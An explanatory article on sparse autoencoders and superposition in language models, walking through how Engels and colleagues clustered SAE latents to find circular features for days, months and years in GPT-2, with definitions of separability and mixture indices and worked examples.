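# Circular and multidimensional features found by clustering sparse autoencoder latents

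## Features, directions and sparse autoencoders

Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in calendar order, so Sunday is next to Monday. They represent the months of the year the same way. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal state into many simple parts called latents. No single latent forms a circle, but when Engels and colleagues grouped similar latents, the latents in a few of the groups together formed a circle of days or months.

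Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. Most of its practitioners had treated each concept in a language model as a single direction in activation space, with a strength attached. Circular features went against this working assumption because a circle needs two directions.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

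A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's embedding, and then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer has an attention block, which copies information from one token's list to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then transforms each list separately. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation vector*. In GPT-2 small it has 768 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in 768-dimensional space.

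Layers do not overwrite this vector. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation vector after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the function that layer computes. The vector at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream* and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and writes to it by addition. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

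If we rotated the whole residual stream space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect any single entry of the vector to mean anything. If the stream has meaningful parts, they are more likely to be directions that involve many entries.

### A feature as a direction with a strength

A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents in its activation vectors, such as the text being in Arabic or the sentence being a question. In the standard picture, each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write two features that are present together as $x_{f_1}W_{f_1} + x_{f_2}W_{f_2}$, where the $W$s are the directions and the $x$s the strengths. A feature's strength can depend on the text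 in an arbitrarily complicated way, but the activation vector has to be the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its strength.

Representing features as directions is convenient for the network because a neuron in the next layer first takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries. With the right weights, that sum alone picks out one feature.

A good deal of evidence also suggested that networks represent features as directions. In the classic case, from word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though gender and royalty each had a direction. Later work found directions in language models for the truth of a statement and for the latitude and longitude of a place. Neel Nanda and co-workers also found directions in a network trained on the board game Othello, which had seemed to store the board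 in some non-linear form until they described the contents of the squares differently. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, single out that reversal as especially telling.

The *linear representation hypothesis* generalises from cases like these. As Engels and colleagues set it out, the hypothesis historically made two claims:

1. Every feature is one-dimensional: its values lie along a line.
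2. An activation vector is a sparse sum of such features, meaning that only a few of the many possible features contribute to any one vector.

The claim that features are one-dimensional is separate from the claim that they add together, since circular features could also be added. The 2022 definition combined the two, as Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) later acknowledged. The calendar circles count against the first claim but not the second.

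### Superposition

A model that predicts arbitrary text must keep track of far more than 768 properties. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, GPT-2 would run out of room at 768. *Superposition* is the proposed way round this: the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only almost orthogonal. Engels and colleagues, paraphrasing the 2022 work, state the one-dimensional superposition hypothesis as follows (with the notation slightly simplified):

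$$x(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\, v_i$$

Here $t$ is the input text, $x(t)$ is the activation vector, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(t)$ is a single number giving the feature's strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. There are many more features than dimensions. The directions are pairwise *δ-orthogonal*, meaning that the dot product of any two, taken as unit vectors, is at most some small δ in absolute value.

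Superposition causes interference between features, so it depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Suppose a later layer reads feature 1 by taking the dot product of $x$ with $v_1$. The result is $f_1$ plus a small error from every other active feature. If three others are active at strength 1 and δ is 0.05, the reading can be off by up to 0.15. If three hundred are active, it can be off by up to 15 and may be worthless.

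Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it represented more than two, with some overlap between their directions. The data were synthetic, and they acknowledged in the 2022 paper that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

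In theory, superposition is possible on a very large scale. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to recover every feature's strength with a weighted sum, and nearly that many are necessary. For a fixed $k$, the number of features a model can store therefore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The paper also shows that, contrary to a common simplification, two features can have quite similar directions and still be readable, provided that the weights for reading one are almost orthogonal to the direction of the other.

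### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength. Researchers know neither the directions nor the strengths in advance and must infer both from millions of vectors $x$. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns the two together by reconstructing activation vectors from a few active units. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, a vector goes through three steps.

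The *encoder* computes one number for each latent, a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. The *ReLU* function then sets every negative number to zero and leaves the positive ones alone, so that most latents end up switched off:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

Finally the *decoder* rebuilds the vector. Each latent has a direction of its own, the *decoder vector* $d_i$, and the decoder multiplies each one by the latent's activation and adds up the results:

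$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Apart from the constant $b_d$, this is the superposition formula again, with learned directions in place of the unknown ones. The full set of latents is the SAE's *dictionary*. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small over a great many vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. This penalty is commonly the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty). Counting the active latents would be ideal, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. With the L1 penalty, the decoder vectors have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making every activation tiny and every decoder vector enormous.

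A toy case with two dimensions and three latents shows what the penalty does. Let the decoder vectors be $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, each of length 1, and set the constants to zero. Suppose the input is $x = (3, 4)$ and the encoder's weights for the three latents are $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The weighted sums are −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which equals $x$. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.5, all from the penalty.

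A different encoder could have produced activations of 3, 4 and 0. That copy is perfect too, because $3d_1 + 4d_2$ also equals $(3, 4)$, but the penalty is now 0.7. Training therefore pushes towards the solution with one latent pointing straight at the data, and away from the one in which two latents share the work. (The preference becomes important once the data lie on a circle.)

The penalty also teaches the SAE to produce activations that are slightly too small. An activation of 4.95 gives a slightly worse copy than 5 but a slightly lower total loss, 0.4975. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes this shrinkage as a general fault of the L1 penalty. Later designs, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists, change the training method, for instance by keeping only the *k* largest activations for each vector and dropping the penalty.

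Real dictionaries are much bigger. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues used SAEs that Bloom (2024) released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each has 24,576 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the residual stream, and Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of web text. At layer 7, where Engels and colleagues found the GPT-2 circles, an average of 57 latents are active on a token, about one in 430. Their sum accounts for 93 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors. When Bloom replaced the original vectors with the SAE's copies, GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.3 to 3.45, so the copies are good but lose some information the model uses.

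### Comparing directions

*Cosine similarity* measures how alike two decoder vectors are. It is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, orthogonal vectors 0 and opposite vectors −1. In the toy dictionary, $d_1$ and $d_2$ score 0, while $d_2$ and $d_3$ score 0.8. High scores stand out more in a large space, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically score within a few hundredths of zero. Two latents whose decoder vectors score 0.8 there add nearly the same thing to the stream.

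The decoder vector is the natural choice for comparing latents, though each latent also has a direction in its encoder weights. When Nanda replicated the 2023 work on another small model, the median cosine similarity between a latent's two directions was only 0.5. Nanda's explanation is that the encoder weights must detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder vector only has to match the feature's direction.

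*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If seven points are evenly spaced on a circle in a tilted plane within the 768 dimensions, all of their spread is in that plane. The first two components therefore span the plane, and plotting the points along them shows the circle undistorted. PCA cannot replace an SAE, because it returns at most 768 directions, all orthogonal, and superposition by definition involves more directions than that. PCA is useful here for making a shape visible once another method has isolated the right points.

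### One latent at a time

In 2023 and 2024, researchers mostly interpreted latents one at a time. This made sense in theory, because each latent should be one feature if each feature is one direction and an SAE recovers those directions. Much of the literature calls latents "features", which assumes that each latent is one feature.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP of a one-layer model and found that the latents were easier to interpret than the neurons. They studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. To see whether this was typical, one of the team scored a sample of latents and neurons for how well a single explanation fitted their behaviour, without knowing which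 was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the scorer could not form any hypothesis, while anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Only one person did the scoring, but latents also did better in an automated test, in which the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron from examples and then used it to predict activity on new text.

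Tools for interpreting latents also present them one at a time. Bloom generated a separate dashboard for each latent, showing the text that activates it most, and the website Neuronpedia lets visitors look up Bloom's latents by number on pages such as *6-RES-JB*. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes examining the inputs that most activate an individual latent as a standard way to interpret it. Such a dashboard can show that a latent fires on "Monday", but not that its direction lies between those of the latents for "Sunday" and "Tuesday".

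Early results suggested that the relations between latents mattered. Before 2023 the Anthropic group had pictured features as separate one-dimensional objects that push one another apart and so are roughly evenly spaced. But in the dictionaries, latents with related meanings had similar decoder vectors and formed clumps. Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. A dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, one mostly for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text, and a dictionary of 16,384 had even more.

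Bricken and colleagues offered several explanations. Related features might tend to occur together, or they might have similar effects on the model's output, which they thought was the more central explanation. They also suggested that some features might not be one-dimensional. A model might represent a concept on a "feature manifold", a curve or curved surface of possible values, in which case no finite list of directions would be the one correct description of it. An SAE with more latents would cut the same manifold into smaller pieces, which might be why the splitting never seemed to stop.

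## When a feature needs more than one dimension

Showing that a model has a truly two-dimensional feature requires a test that rules out pairs of unrelated features. The strengths of any two features can be used as the coordinates of a point in a plane, even if the features don't form a single concept. For example, one could do this with the year in which a text is set and how angry it sounds.

Engels and colleagues define a *d*-dimensional feature as a function $f$ that maps a subset of the possible inputs to points in *d*-dimensional space, and they call the feature active on that subset. Their one-dimensional example maps each integer token to its value, so "7" maps to 7, and it is active only on integer tokens. Over a large body of text, the function produces a cloud of points, and they test whether the feature needs all *d* dimensions by looking at the shape of that cloud.

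### Separable features and mixtures

A feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its cloud divides the coordinates into two groups, $a$ and $b$, that meet at least one of these conditions:

1. The feature is *separable*, meaning that the two groups are statistically independent: $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$.
2. The feature is a *mixture*, meaning that part of the distribution collapses onto a lower-dimensional set: $p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$, with $w$ between 0 and 1.

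In the second formula, $\delta(b)$ puts all the probability at $b = 0$, so the feature does not use the $b$ coordinates for a fraction $w$ of the inputs. (This δ is unrelated to the δ of δ-orthogonality.) The two parts of the mixture must not overlap. A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift makes it separable or a mixture.

Latitude and longitude are the standard example of a separable feature. Every place has both, but in the idealised case knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Engels and colleagues see no reason to treat them as one feature just because they occur together. Their example of a mixture is the breed of a dog, if the model gives each breed its own direction. A poodle then has a value of 1 on the poodle axis and 0 on all the others. The data as a whole span many dimensions, although each dog has a nonzero value on only one.

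Signal-processing researchers had already studied the first condition. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis called a random vector irreducible if it contains no lower-dimensional independent component. Theis proved that any random vector with a finite covariance splits into independent, irreducible components in essentially one way, provided that the normally distributed part counts as a single block. But Theis allowed any invertible linear map, whereas Engels and colleagues allow only rotations and shifts. The difference matters under superposition, where feature directions are not quite at right angles. Suppose a model stores two independent features along directions 60 degrees apart. A linear map that widens the angle to 90 degrees separates them, but no rotation does unless both are normally distributed. The pair therefore fails the first condition, even though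 the condition is supposed to catch such pairs.

### Two graded indices

Real data never satisfy either equation exactly. Even latitude and longitude are not quite independent, since a place at 45 degrees south is almost certainly in New Zealand, Chile or Argentina. Engels and colleagues therefore measure how close the data come to satisfying each condition.

The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ that any rotation achieves:

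$$S(f) = \min I(a; b)$$

Mutual information is the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent. A low index therefore means that some rotation splits the feature into almost independent parts.

Engels and colleagues estimate the index for clouds in two dimensions, where a rotation is just an angle. They centre the cloud, rescale it to a standard size and try 1,000 angles. At each angle they lay a grid of 40 by 40 cells over the cloud and work out $s_{ij}$, the share of points in the cell at column $i$ and row $j$. The mutual information is then

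$$I = \sum_{i,j} s_{ij} \log_2 \frac{s_{ij}}{q_i\, r_j}$$

where $q_i$ is the share of points in the whole of column $i$ and $r_j$ the share in the whole of row $j$. The lowest of the 1,000 results is the estimate.

The *ε-mixture index* measures how much of the cloud fits into a narrow band:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

The vector $v$ sets the band's orientation, and the number $c$ sets its position. The square root is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the points from the band's centre line. Engels and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so the band extends a tenth of that distance to either side. The index is the largest share of points that any such band contains, and a high share suggests a mixture. *Notes on Geometry Papers*, a reader's commentary, gives the example of a supposedly two-dimensional feature that uses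 mostly one direction on 60 per cent of its tokens and mostly the other on the other 40 per cent. If $v$ points along the second direction, 60 per cent of the values are near zero, so the index is about 0.6.

To find the best band, Engels and colleagues run gradient descent on $v$ and $c$. The number of points inside a band changes in jumps, so they give the band soft edges and gradually sharpen them over 10,000 steps. The final score is an ordinary count of the points inside the band they find. That band may not be the best one, but it can't hold more points than the best one, so any error in the score makes the feature look less like a mixture than it is.

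### What a circle scores

The mixture index of an ideal circle takes only a short calculation, which Engels and colleagues do not give. Suppose points are spread uniformly around a circle of radius 1, and ε is 0.1. The circle is symmetric, so the band's orientation makes no difference and only its distance $t$ from the centre matters. The mean squared distance of the points from the band's centre line is $\tfrac{1}{2} + t^2$, so the half-width is $0.1\sqrt{0.5 + t^2}$.

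A band through the centre has a half-width of 0.071. It crosses the circle at two places, almost at right angles, and contains only 4.5 per cent of the points. A band near the rim contains many more, because the circle runs nearly parallel to it there and the formula makes the band wider. The band contains the most points at $t = 0.887$, where its half-width is 0.113 and its outer edge just touches the rim. It then covers everything more than 0.773 from the centre in its direction, which is an arc of 79 degrees, or about 22 per cent of the circle.

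If the feature is seven equally likely points at the corners of a regular heptagon, one for each day of the week, instead of a circle, a line through two corners contains 2/7 of the points, or 29 per cent. With ε at 0.1, no band is wide enough to include a third corner, so the heptagon's index is 0.29.

Engels and colleagues do not discuss a problem this creates for the strict definition. We can rotate and shift the heptagon so that the line through those two corners is $b = 0$. Then 2/7 of the probability lies on the line and 5/7 lies off it, which meets the second condition with $w = 2/7$. The heptagon is a mixture, so it is reducible. The same argument works for any finite set of points in a plane, unless they all lie on one line, in which case the feature is already one-dimensional. In more dimensions, a plane or hyperplane through a few of the points replaces the line.

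If a model gave each day of the week one fixed point, the days would be reducible under the strict definition, even if the points formed a perfect circle. The claim that they are irreducible therefore has to depend on the graded indices, unless the model also uses points on the circle between the days. Engels and colleagues tested that possibility separately in Mistral 7B.

The seven days on a circle and seven breeds of dog are both sets of mutually exclusive values, and the strict definition makes both mixtures. The graded mixture index still separates them. If seven equally common breeds each have their own axis and $v$ lies along the poodle axis, six of the breeds have a value of exactly zero, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. The index for the heptagon formed by the days is much closer to the circle's than to the breeds'.

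The same kind of calculation gives both indices for a few simple shapes, again with ε at 0.1 and with all points equally likely in the last three rows:

| Cloud in a plane | Mixture index | Separability index (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.08 | 0 |
| Uniform circle | 0.22 | no limit as the grid gets finer |
| 12 corners of a dodecagon | 0.25 | 1.58 |
| 7 corners of a heptagon | 0.29 | 1.95 |
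| 4 corners of a square | 0.50 | 0 |

The normal distribution has the lowest mixture index, lower than the circle's, but it is perfectly separable. A low mixture index is therefore evidence of irreducibility only if the separability index is also high. Four evenly spaced points on a circle would be a natural way to represent the seasons, but they form a square, and if the square is rotated so that its sides line up with the axes, its corners are the four combinations of two independent binary variables. The seasons would therefore count as separable and the months would not, although both are cyclical.

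How low a mixture index has to be is partly a matter of judgement. Engels and colleagues ran both tests on four synthetic clouds. A circular one had a mixture index of 0.18 and a separability index of 2.68 bits, and they considered it unlikely to be a mixture. Another had a mixture index of 0.26, and they judged that it probably was a mixture. By that standard, an exact heptagon would also count as a probable mixture. For the real clusters in GPT-2, they set no cut-off and compared the clusters with one another.

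The index also depends on the choice of ε. At ε = 0.01, the circle's index falls to 0.07, while the heptagon's stays at 0.29. A narrow band distinguishes seven points from a circle much better than a wide one does.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, consider groups of mutually exclusive features, such as all the tokens that could have come before the current one. They liken such a group to a variable that takes one value at a time, and they suggest that each group can count as one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. The strict definition rules this out, because features that never occur together form a mixture. But a toy experiment gives their grouping some support. They trained a network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions, with the features in two groups of 20 and never more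 than one active per group. The network gave each group its own subspace, at right angles to the other. If real models do the same, the breeds of dog would share a subspace that forms a unit in the model, even though they are a mixture under the strict definition.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) uses a geometric condition, called local richness, instead of a statistical one. At some fixed distance from the origin, the feature's possible values must include a whole patch of neighbouring directions in its subspace. In a plane this patch is an arc, so a circle meets the condition, but the seven days of the week, arranged as a heptagon, fail it because there are gaps between them. The condition does not depend on how often each value occurs.

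### Superposition with planes as well as lines

With irreducible features defined, Engels and colleagues can restate the superposition hypothesis. In their *multidimensional superposition hypothesis*, an activation vector is a sum of many sparse, low-dimensional, irreducible features:

$$x(t) = \sum_i V_i\, f_i(t)$$

Each $f_i(t)$ is now a short list of numbers, and each $V_i$ is a matrix that maps the list into the model's activation space. For an ideal circle of days in GPT-2 small, $f_i(t)$ would be the cosine and sine of the day's angle, and $V_i$ would have 768 rows and two columns. The feature's contribution to the activation vector would be the first column times the cosine plus the second column times the sine. δ-orthogonality must now hold between every direction in one feature's subspace and every direction in another's.

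The new hypothesis is stricter than the old one because it adds a claim about which one-dimensional features belong together. Any circle can be written as two one-dimensional features, a cosine and a sine, so a vector that fits the new formula also fits the old one. The first version of *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also required the features to be statistically independent of one another wherever they are active together. The formal statement in the published version omits that requirement. Dalili and Mahdavi's version of the hypothesis adds a noise term and limits how many features may be active at once. To recover the features, they assume that fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ are active, where μ plays the role of δ. With μ at 0.05, at most ten features can be active at once.

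Planes take up more room than lines, so one might worry that a model could store far fewer of them. For single directions, a standard result called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees room for at least $e^{Cd\delta^2}$ almost orthogonal vectors in $d$ dimensions, where $C$ is a constant. Engels and colleagues prove bounds on $N$, the largest number of pairwise δ-orthogonal subspaces of dimension $d_{\max}$:

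$$\frac{1}{d_{\max}}\, e^{C_1 d\,\delta^2 / d_{\max}^2} \;\le\; N \;\le\; e^{C_2 (d - d_{\max})\,\delta^2 \log(1/\delta)}$$

(This upper bound comes from the end of the paper's proof. δ is in a slightly different place in the printed theorem.) The number of features that fit still grows exponentially with $d$.

The lower bound comes from grouping single directions into bundles of $d_{\max}$. A unit vector in a bundle combines several directions, so the small overlaps between directions in two bundles add up to roughly $d_{\max}$ times a single overlap. Keeping the total below δ requires directions whose overlaps are $d_{\max}$ times smaller. The exponent contains the square of the overlap, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of $d_{\max}^2$.

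This leaves a wide gap between the bounds. If the lemma guarantees a million single directions at some small δ, bundling guarantees at most about 16 planes, fewer than the 384 that fit into 768 dimensions at exact right angles. The upper bound, however, is almost as high for planes as for lines. Engels and colleagues remark that if the lower bound is reasonably tight, models have a strong incentive to fit each feature into as few dimensions as possible.

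The lower bound is probably far from tight. When the dimension $d$ of the space is large, two random planes are very likely to be almost orthogonal. The chance that they overlap by more than δ shrinks exponentially with $d\delta^2$, just as it does for two random lines, and the second dimension only multiplies that chance by a fixed factor. Random planes therefore avoid most of the loss that comes from bundling. There is still an incentive to save dimensions, but it looks much weaker than the lower bound implies.

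A stored feature is also of little use if later layers cannot read it. Garg and colleagues bound the number of dimensions needed to read features with weighted sums. They prove the bound for features that are single numbers, but it extends to circles, since a point on a circle is two numbers. If at most $k$ of $m$ circles are active, at most $2k$ of $2m$ numbers are non-zero, and on the order of $(2k)^2 \log(2m)$ dimensions are enough to read them all. That is roughly four times as many as $m$ ordinary features need, so a model could store exponentially many circles that its next layer can read directly.

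### A definition based on interventions

Both indices describe where the points lie, and neither measures what the model does with them. Engels and colleagues also considered a definition that starts from the model's behaviour. Take a set of prompts, such as questions of the form "Two days from Monday is", and a rule $h$ for reading the answer off the model's output, such as picking the most likely day. Let $x$ and $x'$ be the activation vectors for any two of the prompts at a given layer and token, let $M$ be the rest of the model's computation, and let $P$ be the projection onto some subspace. The subspace is a *representation space* if replacing that part of $x$ with the same part of $x'$ always changes the answer to the one for $x'$:

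$$h\big(M((I - P)\,x + P x')\big) = h\big(M(x')\big)$$

If the first prompt is about Monday and the second about Friday, the model must now answer "Sunday" instead of "Wednesday". The whole activation space always passes this test, so the relevant subspace is the smallest one that passes. If it has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional.

Such a space is reducible if it splits into two orthogonal representation spaces, with projections $P_1$ and $P_2$, that the model can process separately:

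$$h\big(M(P_1 x) + M(P_2 x)\big) = h\big(M(P_1 x + P_2 x)\big)$$

Suppose the rest of the model runs separately on each part of the feature, and the outputs are added. If the sum always equals the output from running both parts together, the model does not need to combine the parts.

This definition is closer to what most people would mean by a feature that a model uses as a unit. But it requires a specific set of prompts, so a researcher must already have a task in mind. Engels and colleagues set it aside because they wanted to find features without supervision. Researchers can apply the statistical definition to any cloud of activation vectors.

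The paper lists as limitations that its definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based", and that relaxing them produced a degree of reducibility that may be subjective. Whether a feature counts as multidimensional also depends on the text used to test it. If the text mentioned only Saturdays and Sundays, an ideal circle of days would shrink to two points on a line, and the feature would count as one-dimensional even though the model was the same.

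## The clustering search in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

To use their two indices, Engels and colleagues needed clouds of points in which one feature varied and little else did. An SAE does not supply such clouds directly, because each latent adds only one direction. But rebuilding a two-dimensional feature takes several latents, and Engels and colleagues expected those latents to have similar decoder vectors. They therefore looked for groups of similar latents and examined what each group represented jointly. The search has five steps:

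1. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of decoder vectors.
2. Sort the latents into clusters, so that latents with similar decoder vectors end up together.
3. Choose one cluster, run the SAE on a large set of activation vectors, and rebuild each vector using only the latents in that cluster.
4. Apply PCA to the rebuilt vectors and plot them along the first few components.
5. Inspect the plots for shapes such as circles, or compute the separability and mixture indices.

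For a cluster $C$, the rebuilt vector is

$$r_C(x) = \sum_{i \in C} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

which is the decoder's usual sum with every other latent switched off and the constant left out. If no latent in the cluster is active on a token, Engels and colleagues skip that token.

Rebuilding activation vectors from one cluster makes the shapes visible. Dozens of latents are active on a typical token, so the full activation vector for "Monday" contains much that is unrelated to weekdays and could easily hide a circle. Rebuilding also shows more than plotting the decoder vectors, because it gives one point per token instead of one per latent. If a latent for Monday has an activation of 6 on some token and a latent for Tuesday has an activation of 1, the rebuilt vector points almost in Monday's direction but leans slightly towards Tuesday's.

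### Why similar latents should cover a circle

Two directions are enough to span a plane, but an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty, which grows with the sum of the activations, by putting more than two latents on a circle. Take a circle of radius 1 and decoder vectors of length 1. Activations that reconstruct a point exactly can never sum to less than 1, and they sum to exactly 1 only if a latent points straight at the point. With four evenly spaced latents, a point halfway between two of them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, for a sum of 1.41, and the average sum over the whole circle is 1.27. With ten latents, the lowest possible average is 1.03, and even a thousand latents could lower it by only another 0.03.

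Engels and colleagues reasoned that an irreducible two-dimensional feature should appear in a dictionary in one of two ways. If only two latents span its plane, both must be active on nearly every input, because otherwise the feature would be a mixture. The two latents then have a high *Jaccard similarity*, the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If many latents lie in the plane, they can be active on different parts of the feature, so their Jaccard similarity may be low. But many vectors in one plane must lie close together, so neighbouring latents have a high cosine similarity.

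A search by either cosine similarity or Jaccard similarity could miss some circles that fall between these two cases. For example, four latents at right angles have cosine similarities of 0 or −1, and if each is active on half the circle, neighbours have a Jaccard similarity of only one third.

Engels and colleagues checked the reasoning on artificial data, first training SAEs on points spread evenly around a single circle in a plane. An SAE with two latents had to use both on every point. Because activations cannot be negative, two latents can reconstruct only the points inside a wedge whose tip is at the decoder's constant, $b_d$. Training moved this constant away from the centre so that the wedge contained the whole circle. With ten latents, the constant stayed near zero and the decoder vectors spread around the circle, with only some latents active on any one point. The same ten directions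 turned by a few degrees would fit the data equally well, so the individual latents in such a case have no special meaning.

The second test included the clustering step. Each data point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 latents, and almost every latent in use lined up with one of the two planes. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups separated the latents by plane without error, and reconstructing the data from each group recovered the two circles almost exactly. The algorithm had to rely on chains of neighbours because two latents on opposite sides of one circle have a cosine similarity of −1, lower than the 0 between latents in different planes.

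This was an easy test, because the planes did not overlap, only one circle was active at a time, and the algorithm received the correct number of clusters. In a follow-up, *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels tested a case closer to superposition, with 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions and about 16 active at once. An ordinary SAE needs at least four latents for each of these circles, one for each end of two axes. Engels trained one SAE with 12,800 latents and another with 25,600. Both found the planes of the circles but recovered only about half of the variance in the data. The larger SAE put about twice as many latents on each circle. SAEs therefore seem to spread spare latents around circles even when the circles are in superposition.

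### Three circles in GPT-2

For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues divided the roughly 25,000 latents of Bloom's layer 7 SAE by *spectral clustering*. This method treats the latents as a network in which similar latents have strong links. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the links to give each latent a new position, so that latents connected by strong links, directly or through other latents, end up close together. It then groups the latents by position. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and Engels and colleagues chose 1,000, which gives about 25 latents per cluster on average.

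They plotted the first four principal components of about 500 of the 1,000 clusters and inspected the plots by eye. According to Eric Michaud, a co-author, these were the clusters whose latents were most similar to one another on average. The most interesting clusters appeared to contain circles of the days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. Each circle was in calendar order.

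The order of the weekdays around the circle is more surprising than the clustering of their latents, since related latents tend to have similar decoder vectors. Seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, and only one of them is the order of the week. For twelve months, there are almost 20 million orders.

Michaud later listed twelve of the 500 clusters as possibly interesting, including these three, and called the circle of years only a possible circle. Several of the others looked more like lines than circles. In one, numbers were ordered by value along a single component, and others seemed to separate "left" from "right" or "up" from "down". Most of the 500 plots showed nothing obviously interesting.

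### A circle inside a cone

The circles of days and months are in the second and third principal components, and the circle of years is in the third and fourth. The usual PCA plot of the first two components would not show any of these circles.

The first component differs because the points vary in strength as well as in position around the circle. The latents in a cluster have similar decoder vectors, so they all lean in some shared direction. A token on which they are strongly active has a rebuilt vector that is far out in that direction, and a token on which they are weakly active has one close to the origin. An idealised version of the days cluster would be

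$$r = s\,(c\, e_1 + \cos\theta\, e_2 + \sin\theta\, e_3)$$

where $s$ is the strength, θ is the day's angle, $c$ measures how far the latents lean in the shared direction $e_1$, and the three $e$s are unit vectors at right angles. As $s$ grows, the point moves away from the origin and the circle widens in proportion. In this idealised version, the complete shape is a cone with its tip at the origin, and a slice across the cone is a circle.

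The cone's axis is the first principal component if the latents are similar enough. If the strengths are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the variance is $c^2/12$ along the axis and $1/6$ along each of the other two directions, so the axis comes first when $c$ is greater than 1.41. For seven latents, one pointing at each day, that corresponds to an average cosine similarity above about 0.6. A clustering method that selects similar latents will tend to find such groups, so circles will tend not to appear in the first two components.

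Which components show the circle also depends on which latents and tokens are plotted. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels plotted the months again using the 25 latents most active on month tokens instead of a cluster. The circle was again visible in layer 7 of GPT-2, but in the third and fourth components.

### How the circles scored

Engels and colleagues also ranked the GPT-2 clusters with a score that combines the two indices:

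$$S(f)\,\big(1 - M_{0.1}(f)\big)$$

A cluster scores highly if it has a high separability index and a low mixture index. A perfectly separable cluster has a separability index of zero, so it scores zero however low its mixture index is. Out of 1,000 clusters, the days cluster ranked 9th, the years cluster 15th and the months cluster 28th. In a random ranking, all three would land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 times.

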